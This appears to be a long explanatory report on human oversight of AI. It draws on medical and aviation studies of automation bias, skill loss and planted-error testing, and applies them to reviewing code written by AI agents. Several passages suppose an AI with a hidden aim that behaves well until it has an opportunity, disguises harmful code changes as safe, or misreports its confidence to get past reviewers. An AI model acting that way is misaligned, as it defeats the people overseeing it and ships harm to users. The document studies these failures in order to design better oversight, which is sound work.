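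This calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. An AI with a hidden aim could behave well on ordinary work and cause harm only when it had a good opportunity, so even a long record of good behavior might be misleading. A program that reads X-rays can also fail on new patients, but its failures aren't deliberate. The possibility of a hidden aim is the best reason to keep people involved after an AI has outperformed them in tests, provided they have a realistic chance of noticing the harm.

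### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, used an AI to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher.

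Some of the results came later because researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report these for two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cases.

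| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers.

The trial did not show that AI leads to fewer missed cancers, despite Lund University's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases". The interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did so.

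The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but screening with AI found 76 more and left only 11 fewer to appear later. Standard screening might have caught many of the other 65 in the next round, and some might never have caused harm. That last possibility is less worrying because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most associated with unnecessary treatment.

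The AI group had better results even though its radiologists often disagreed with the AI. The program labelled about 1.2% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women. The AI's risk score may also have helped by showing radiologists which cases were more likely to be cancer. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to make radiologists search high-risk cases more carefully and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. Concentrating the likely cancers in a smaller group could also partly counteract the prevalence effect.

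Radiologists may also have learned from experience. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the program more when follow-up examinations confirmed its warnings. Their explanation fits Berger's argument about feedback, though the change could also be due to chance.

MASAI tested the sorting and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. At least one radiologist also read every mammogram, so the trial didn't remove people. The ScreenTrustCAD trial came closer to doing so. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, it found that an AI reading alone detected about 98% as many cancers as standard reading, within the margin the trial counted as no worse.

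### When the harmful changes look safe

A software company could sort its code changes in a similar way, with a person reading only those that an AI rates as risky. But most changes would then have no human reader, whereas every mammogram in MASAI had at least one. The company would also have no equivalent of interval cancers from which to learn reliably what its reviewers had missed. And an AI could try to get a harmful change approved by making it look safe, a problem that breast screening doesn't have.

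Sorting cases by an AI's confidence requires that confidence to be calibrated. For example, the AI should be right on about 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. Calibration can vary by task. In the DeepMind study, using the AI's confidence improved slightly on the AI's accuracy. But on the deception tests that Xu and colleagues used, which are the closest to a monitor's work, confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Even a well-calibrated AI has to report its confidence honestly, and a company can't assume it will if the AI is rating its own work.

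Suppose the company lets the assistant approve the 930 changes it doesn't flag and sends only the other 70 to the reviewer. Even if she judges all 70 correctly, the 10 harmful changes among the 930 still get through. The company would then be right on 99% of its decisions, and training the reviewer more could not raise that figure.

Now suppose the assistant rates all 50 harmful changes as safe but still flags the same 30 harmless ones. The reviewer correctly approves all 30, and the 50 harmful changes get through without anyone reading them. To her, the assistant seems too cautious, because every flag was a false alarm. Her manager might then make it flag even fewer changes.

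### Reading a random sample

The company can guard against this by applying the blind re-review described earlier to a random sample of the changes the assistant rates as safe. The table shows the chance of finding at least one harmful change if the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones she reads.

| Share of unflagged changes read | Changes to read | If 10 are harmful | If 50 are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
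| 5% | about 50 | 30% | 83% |
| 10% | about 95 | 52% | 97% |
| 20% | about 190 | 78% | over 99% |

With a 10% sample, the reviewer would find only three or four of the 50 harmful changes on average. But from even one, the company would learn that the assistant's safe ratings are unreliable, and it could then stop approving changes automatically. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting a widespread failure than at blocking individual harmful changes.

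If the reviewer reads 10% of the unflagged changes and finds nothing wrong, the unflagged changes could still include about 40 harmful ones. If she found nothing in ten such batches, the company could be fairly confident that the average was no more than about four per batch. But if she tended to miss the same harmful changes as the assistant, and caught only 24% of those she read instead of 70%, her chance of finding at least one of the 50 with a 10% sample would fall from 97% to 70%.

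The sample has to be unpredictable, so a program that neither the agent nor the assistant can influence should choose it. The company could also mix the sampled changes with the flagged ones and hide the ratings until the reviewer has decided. In the original example, a 10% sample contains 93 changes, of which about one is harmful. Adding the 70 flagged changes makes a queue of 163, of which about 41 are harmful, so the reviewer would expect to find problems and have less reason to skim. The company could also use the sampled changes to check whether the assistant is still more accurate than she is, which it can't do if people never judge the changes that the assistant approves.

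To catch the most serious harms, the company can choose which changes people review by what the changes could damage, rather than by how safe the assistant rates them. Suppose that 60 of the 930 unflagged changes affect payments, passwords or backups, and that 6 of the 10 harmful changes are among them. Reviewers who read all 60 would catch about four of the six, while reviewers who read 60 at random would catch one harmful change about half the time. A simple program can check which files a change touches without relying on the assistant's judgment. But an agent might cause harm through a file that nobody thought was important, so the company would still need to sample the rest.

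## Which ways of presenting advice keep the overseer's judgment independent?

Once a company has chosen which changes a person will read, it must also decide what she sees and in what order. If the assistant's verdict is already on the screen when she opens the code, she may read the code mainly to confirm it. Medicine and aviation have long used "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs, and requiring a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

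### Deciding before seeing the advice

Under a commit-first rule, a person records a judgment before seeing the machine's advice. She can then use the advice to correct that judgment, but not as her starting point.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this rule and two similar ones on 199 people recruited online. Each person looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

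| What people saw | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Suggestion after answering, waiting or clicking | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The delayed suggestions reduced over-reliance, but people who saw them still caught far fewer of the AI's errors than people who had no AI. They also did no better overall. Judging by the figures, they were correct about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately, so the delays may also have made people a little less willing to take good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research consistent with this, in which suggestions helped physicians much less after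 they had formed a hypothesis.

The experiment also can't show how well commit-first works by itself. Buçinca and her colleagues analysed the three delayed designs as one group, then compared them with each other and found no significant differences. Some people in the button group may have avoided bad advice just by never clicking.

When the AI was wrong, people generally did worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A company that chooses its review screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer could therefore end up with the one on which they miss the most errors.

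### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested commit-first on 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer, saw the verdict and then answered again.

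The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who committed to their own verdict first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's verdict first scored 65%. Afterwards, only three people in each group mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 of the 48 said they had noticed a decline.

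This is stronger evidence that commit-first didn't help than that it did harm. The change in results across the four blocks differed significantly between the two groups. But with 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a simple comparison of the last block gives a p-value of about 0.09. The data are compatible with anything from a 2-point benefit to a 27-point loss.

The participants' unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, and from the second block onwards it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict. They had often given the right answer and then abandoned it, so an inability to judge heart sounds without help doesn't explain why they changed their answers.

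They had some reason to do so, because the researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate. Suppose a doctor knows that she is right 80% of the time by herself, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. There are only two possible answers, so when she and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.2) ÷ (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

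If she believes the 96%, she should accept the AI's answer when it disagrees with hers. In the last block, doing so would have been wrong every time, because the AI contradicted all her correct answers and agreed with all her mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants became less confident in their first answers, although those answers had not become less accurate. They tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

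The people judging meals had more information for checking the advice, because the simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who compared the list with the picture could see that it had missed, say, the potatoes. The AI in the heart-sound trial output only "normal" or "abnormal". Committing to an answer before seeing the advice can make a person notice a disagreement, but she also needs some way to find out which answer is right.

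The two experiments also agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, people who formed their own view first, or at least had time to, still did worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who didn't have its advice.

### Keeping the first answer

A company can avoid some of this loss by keeping the answer the reviewer gives before she sees the assistant's rating. Suppose she reads the 10 harmful changes that the assistant failed to flag. If she misses 30% of harmful changes, independently of the assistant, she will object to 7 of them. If she then sees the assistant's "safe" ratings and withdraws half of her objections, 6 or 7 harmful changes will get through instead of 3. The company could let her withdraw an objection but have a second person read the change before approving it. The second person would also spend some time on harmless changes, because the reviewer will have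 objected to some of those too.

The first answers are also useful as a record. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the AI on about 26% of the recordings in the first block and 80% in the last. A simple program that counts disagreements would flag this change even if the doctor didn't notice it. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can track results across many cases. But in code review, where most changes are harmless, an assistant could become much worse at catching harmful ones with little effect on the overall rate of disagreement. The rate would not rise at all if the reviewer started to miss the same changes as the assistant.

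The bigger difficulty is that commit-first requires a person to form a judgment without help. A doctor can listen to a heart recording repeatedly in a few minutes, but a reviewer can't form an independent view of 27 hours of work in half an hour. She could make a narrower commitment by reading the original request before opening the summary and writing down which files the change should touch, what could go wrong and which test would convince her. If the agent was supposed to change the colour of a button and also edited the login code, her notes would make this stand out. Such partial commitments would miss a harmful change inside the files she expected, and neither experiment tested them.

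### Explanations a reviewer can check

A reviewer who can't redo the work could use an explanation to decide which parts to check. But the explanation could also just make the verdict more convincing, as it did for the DeepMind raters, who accepted more wrong verdicts when they saw the AI's reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues compared several kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

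| What the radiologists saw | AI's first choice was right | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the AI's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The table supports this conclusion only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or just the diagnosis.

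Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. In one check, the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The groups' accuracy was then 94% with reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with a single diagnosis, and reasoning had no significant advantage. This check leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, and reasoning still came out ahead in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. The AI alone did better than any of the groups, so this is another experiment in which people would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

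At least the reasoning didn't make wrong diagnoses more persuasive, though it seems to have done so with the DeepMind raters' verdicts. This may be because the radiologists had the scan in front of them and knew how to read it. If the AI's argument depended on a mass in the liver, they could look for it.

### When a list looks complete

Radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the ranked list most of the time when it was wrong, even though the right diagnosis was lower on the list in three of those seven cases. The list looks like the most cautious format because it shows other possible diagnoses, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make it seem complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. The formats were wrong on different cases, which may explain some of the difference in results between them.

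Liu and Gao saw a similar effect in an AI reviewer before their main study of security auditors. They gave a model 30 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version. With notes a program had produced about the code, the model judged both versions correctly in 11 pairs. When they turned the same notes into a checklist, this fell to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe after working through the list. Thirty pairs is a small test, and people may behave differently, but a checklist for code reviewers should probably include the question "what could go wrong that isn't on this list?"

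An explanation is useful if it is easier to check than the work itself. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* cites a Stanford analysis that found this condition and a second one, that people need a meaningful incentive to examine the output. In code review, a warning often meets the first condition. If the assistant reports that line 212 deletes the backups, the reviewer can read line 212. An assurance that a change is safe is much harder to check because it covers every line. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with the harmful changes the assistant has missed.

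The assistant can make an assurance easier to check by breaking it into claims that a reviewer could prove wrong, such as "this change opens no new network connections" or "these 14 tests failed before the change and pass now". It should also list what it did not examine. Even then, a language model can write a plausible argument for an answer that it reached in some other way, so the reviewer should test each claim rather than treat the explanation as a record of the assistant's reasoning.

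Confidence scores give the overseer even less to work with, because she can see from a score of 60% that she should be careful, but not where to look. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence score when the AI was unsure worked no better than the explanation alone. The DeepMind raters also accepted wrong verdicts that came with low confidence scores.

### A second person at the same screen

Airlines use two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person also helps catch a machine's mistakes, using the same flight simulator as before. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and the map, and solved multiplication problems to imitate a copilot's other duties.

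Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals on either measure. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid also made no difference.

If a student alone misses about 31% of the unannounced events, two students watching independently would both miss only about 10%, or roughly 0.6 of the six. The pairs missed far more than that. The multiplication problems probably took up some of the copilot's attention, and each student may have relied on the other to watch. Skitka cites earlier research on spotting brief flashes, in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Both students also saw the same announcements from the same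 aid, so both had the same reason to stop looking.

Professional crews have training and set procedures that the students lacked. A related study found automation bias in two-pilot crews as well, but it didn't test pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

Two code reviewers who share a screen, an assistant and a deadline are in a similar position to the students. If a company wants two independent opinions, it needs the blind re-review described earlier. The second reviewer should also know that her answer counts separately, so that she doesn't leave the work to her colleague. This costs about twice as much as a single review, and it still won't catch a problem hidden too well for either reviewer to find.

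### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

Holding reviewers accountable could make them check more carefully, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable for their performance. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a laboratory experiment in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for their flights that an experimenter can't add much to that feeling.

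Lerner (2003) reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make it worse, depending on the circumstances. Accountability could easily make automation bias worse if a reviewer has to justify her rejections but not her approvals. She would then have the same reason to defer as a doctor who expects more blame for overriding an aid than for following it. If she has to justify her approvals too, she has a reason to look for evidence both for and against approval.

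Holding the reviewer accountable for accuracy also requires knowing which of her decisions were right. Experimenters know this because they plant the errors, but a company often doesn't know. It can instead hold the reviewer accountable for how she reached her decision, for example by asking her to name the evidence that convinced her and checking a sample of her answers against the log of files she opened. She could still open the right files without thinking about them, so the company would also need some cases with known answers. Holding her accountable in any of these ways is fair only if she has enough time to do the work.

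### Could a reviewer check the basis of the advice?

American law already includes a test of whether a professional can judge a machine's advice independently. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves.

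The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets this condition in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). FDA says developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how it works and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. FDA warns against overloading the clinician with information, and says some developers may need to test whether their design meets the condition.

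Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could cover many situations in health care.

FDA's approach has two weaknesses that matter for AI oversight. The first is that the condition concerns what the software is intended to let people do, not whether they catch its mistakes. Participants in the heart-sound trial received some of the information that FDA recommends, including a description of the training data and the AI's accuracy in validation. They did not learn why the AI had called a particular sound abnormal, so the information gave them a reason to trust the AI but no way to check it.

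Second, a format can seem to leave the decision to the doctor without doing so. The FDA accepts a ranked list of options as a way to support a clinician's judgment, but the radiologists followed wrong advice most often when they saw such a list.

A version for AI reviewers could keep most of FDA's headings.

| What FDA asks developers to provide | Equivalent for a code reviewer |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose and intended users | The kinds of change on which the company has tested the assistant, and the skills a reviewer needs |
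| The data the software needs, and their quality | The files and logs the assistant read, and whether it relied on the agent's own explanation |
| How the software works, and its results in clinical studies | How often the assistant misses harmful changes of this kind, including deliberately hidden ones |
| Missing or unexpected data about this patient | The files the assistant did not read and the tests it could not run |
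| Enough time to review the basis | A time limit based on how long it takes to check the main claims |

The company should also test results. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: people using the AI should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than people alone. A stricter form of the second standard suits a reviewer whose job is to catch the assistant's mistakes. When the assistant is wrong, she should do at least as well with it as without it.

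The delayed suggestions in the meal experiment would fail this test, since people caught 27% of the AI's errors with them and 49% without any AI. Both groups in the heart-sound trial would probably fail too. The DeepMind display that showed only evidence would pass, with 64.0% using the display against 61.5% without it, but the difference is too small to show that the evidence helped on those cases.

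For long tasks, the time condition may be impossible to meet. A reviewer with half an hour for 27 hours of work has too little time to check the advice, much like a doctor in an emergency but without the urgency. When medical software fails FDA's condition, FDA regulates it as a device and may require evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. A company could apply the same principle to its AI assistant. If reviewers can't check the basis of its advice, their approval is weak evidence that a change is safe, and the company needs much stronger evidence that the assistant itself catches harmful changes.

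## Which training, testing and reporting practices carry over from aviation and medicine?

Asking a reviewer for her own judgment before she sees the assistant's rating helps only if she can still judge code without the assistant. Someone who works with an assistant every day might gradually lose that ability. Airlines and hospitals have ways to keep people in practice, test them and learn from their mistakes, but these depend on conditions that AI oversight often doesn't meet.

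### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. It compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

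In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

A change in the patients might explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything and had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

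The results from the days with AI make it less clear that the doctors lost skill. On those days they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so one might expect it to make up for a modest loss of skill. Detection could have fallen both with and without AI simply because the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already made the doctors worse when they worked without it. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

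In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on a tool for one task may be shifting their attention to other tasks, and that this shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their own work "hypothesis-generating".

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

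| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the trial could have missed a moderate decline, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

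Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI might therefore make people less vigilant only while they use it regularly. If so, the effect would fade in doctors who give up the tool but could persist in a software reviewer, who probably uses her assistant every day.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

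People in aviation have worried about skill loss for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to steer turned off.

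The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the navigation computer, some lost track of where they were or what to do next. The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, and pilots often had difficulty recognising failures on their own. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The study didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it can't prove that automation caused the problems.

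*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual control. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that the accuracy of their manual approaches varied with their level of practice and training. But mental skills matter more for an overseer, because her job is to notice that something is wrong when no warning appears.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has responded with training and with practice on ordinary flights. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists manoeuvres the FAA had added to airlines' training requirements, such as recovering from a stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. It also encourages pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when conditions permit, sometimes for an entire departure or arrival. It advises airlines against setting quotas for hand flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific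 evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is also advisory, makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually.

### Practising a task nobody can do alone

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals. Doctors would regularly work or train with the AI switched off, and hospitals would measure their performance with and without it separately. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure of skill loss:

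drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

They tried it only in a computer simulation. With real people, chance can look like drift. A reviewer who judged 80% of 50 test cases correctly in January and 74% of another 50 in July would have a drift of −1 point a month. But the margin of error on that six-point fall is about 16 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

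A bigger difficulty is that pilots learned to fly by hand before they relied on an autopilot, whereas an overseer may never have been able to do the AI's work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had, from "never-skilling", in which people fail to develop an ability because AI does the work they would have learned it from. Never-skilling could affect a new reviewer who has always had an assistant, and turning the assistant off would reveal the problem without fixing it.

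People can still learn a skill when they train with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared six endoscopists after training and found that those who had trained with AI performed better independently. Six people is a very small sample, and colonoscopy may be an unusually good case. When the tool marks a growth, the trainee can look at it and learn what she overlooked, but a code reviewer learns much less from a verdict on a long piece of code.

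A reviewer can practise the smaller tasks that make up a review, such as judging a 50-line change to the login code, writing a test from the original request, or checking an agent's claim against a log, but no amount of practice will let her redo 27 hours of work in half an hour. A company can then compare how well she does these tasks with and without the assistant. But good results on short changes don't show that she would notice a problem spread across a very large one.

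Manual flying also gives the crew a fallback when the automation fails. The closest equivalent for an overseer is being able to stop the agent, restore the last working version and keep the service running without it. A company can rehearse this even if none of its staff could do the agent's work. For example, it could halt an agent halfway through moving a test database and time how long the on-call engineer takes to recover the database.

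### Letting people experience a failure

Telling people that an aid can fail has had disappointing results, as with Skitka's students and the DeepMind raters. Letting people see the aid fail seems to work better, but mainly for the kind of failure they have seen.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check the system. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students knew about both misses.

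In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed this fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). Seeing the aid fail once had apparently helped the first group more than the warning had. The first comparison involved groups of only 10 and 11 people, but the difference was statistically significant.

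The training made almost no difference to whether students followed wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them followed it. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't look harder for faults that the aid had failed to report.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with the same simulated spacecraft. The experimenters warned all 88 students to check every diagnosis the aid gave, and half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail.

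Five of the 11 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong. When the researchers questioned them, four of the five seemed not to have taken in the readings. A log of the files a reviewer opened would not show whether the reviewer had taken them in.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people in both experiments still made mistakes, but a reduction from 9 errors to 2 would be well worth having. It's less clear how long the benefit lasts, because both experiments tested people within hours of the failure.

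A code reviewer's training should therefore include changes that the assistant should have flagged but didn't, as well as false statements in its summaries. She should find out what she missed each time. The failures also need to be ones that her current assistant makes, because a new model may make different mistakes. She should also learn how often the assistant fails in real use, because a session full of planted failures could otherwise lead her to reject good advice.

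### Fictional weapons and planted errors

Airport screeners get this kind of lesson repeatedly during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and the software then shows her whether she caught or missed it. Real bags rarely provide this feedback, because a screener who misses a real knife may never find out.

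A seeded test of code review would work the same way. The company would add known errors to the reviewer's queue without saying which changes contain them, and count how many she misses. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was essentially a large seeded test, with one planted command for each of 1,053 testers. That sample was large enough to estimate the share of commands they caught to within about 2 percentage points.

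One company's reviewers will see far fewer planted errors. The number needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the true miss rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The table assumes that a reviewer misses 30% of the errors and sees 20 planted ones a month.

| Margin of error | Planted errors needed | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
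| 20 percentage points | about 20 | 1 month |
| 10 points | about 80 | 4 months |
| 5 points | about 320 | 16 months |
| 2 points | about 2,000 | more than 8 years |

Measuring a change takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, the company would need about 350 planted errors in each of two periods. Ten reviewers who each saw 20 a month would provide enough for each period in less than two months, so the company can detect a change across the whole team long before it can detect one in any individual. Punishing a reviewer for one bad month would be unfair, because a reviewer whose true miss rate is 30% could miss anywhere from 2 to 10 of the 20 by luck.

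The most useful number is how often the reviewer misses errors that the assistant has also missed. If the assistant catches 80% of the planted errors, only one in five will test this, so the company will need to plant about 400 to get 80 useful ones. It can save time by planting errors it already knows the assistant misses.

Planting errors also makes them more common than in normal work. In the running example, 10 of the 930 unflagged code changes are harmful, or about 1%. Planting 40 more would raise the share to about 5%. Given the prevalence effect, this may help the reviewer stay alert, but she would then probably miss a larger share of errors in a queue without planted ones than in the test.

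### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A picture of a gun in a suitcase looks much like a real one, but it is harder to know what a serious error by an advanced AI will look like. If a company tests reviewers by planting copies of errors that were caught in the past, the test will leave out the errors that nobody caught. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the planted errors, half of the real errors resemble them, and she misses 60% of the other half. Her true miss rate is 40%, twice the rate the test shows.

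Errors that got through review and came to light later are better material, because at least one person has already missed them. The company can also ask a separate team to plant hidden flaws and write misleading summaries to go with them. An AI could produce many such flaws, but they might share a recognisable style and would be limited to the kinds of error that AI can produce.

A planted code flaw is also more dangerous than a fictional gun, which disappears from the screen when the screener moves on. If a code reviewer approves a planted security hole, it could end up in the released software. The company therefore has to put planted changes in a separate copy of the code and automatically block them from release. It should keep the list of planted changes where neither the coding agent nor the assistant can read it.

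### Loosening review in stages

Seeded tests measure the reviewer's performance, but an organisation also has to decide when an AI has done well enough to need less review. Hospitals face a similar question with new doctors, who get less supervision as they gain experience.

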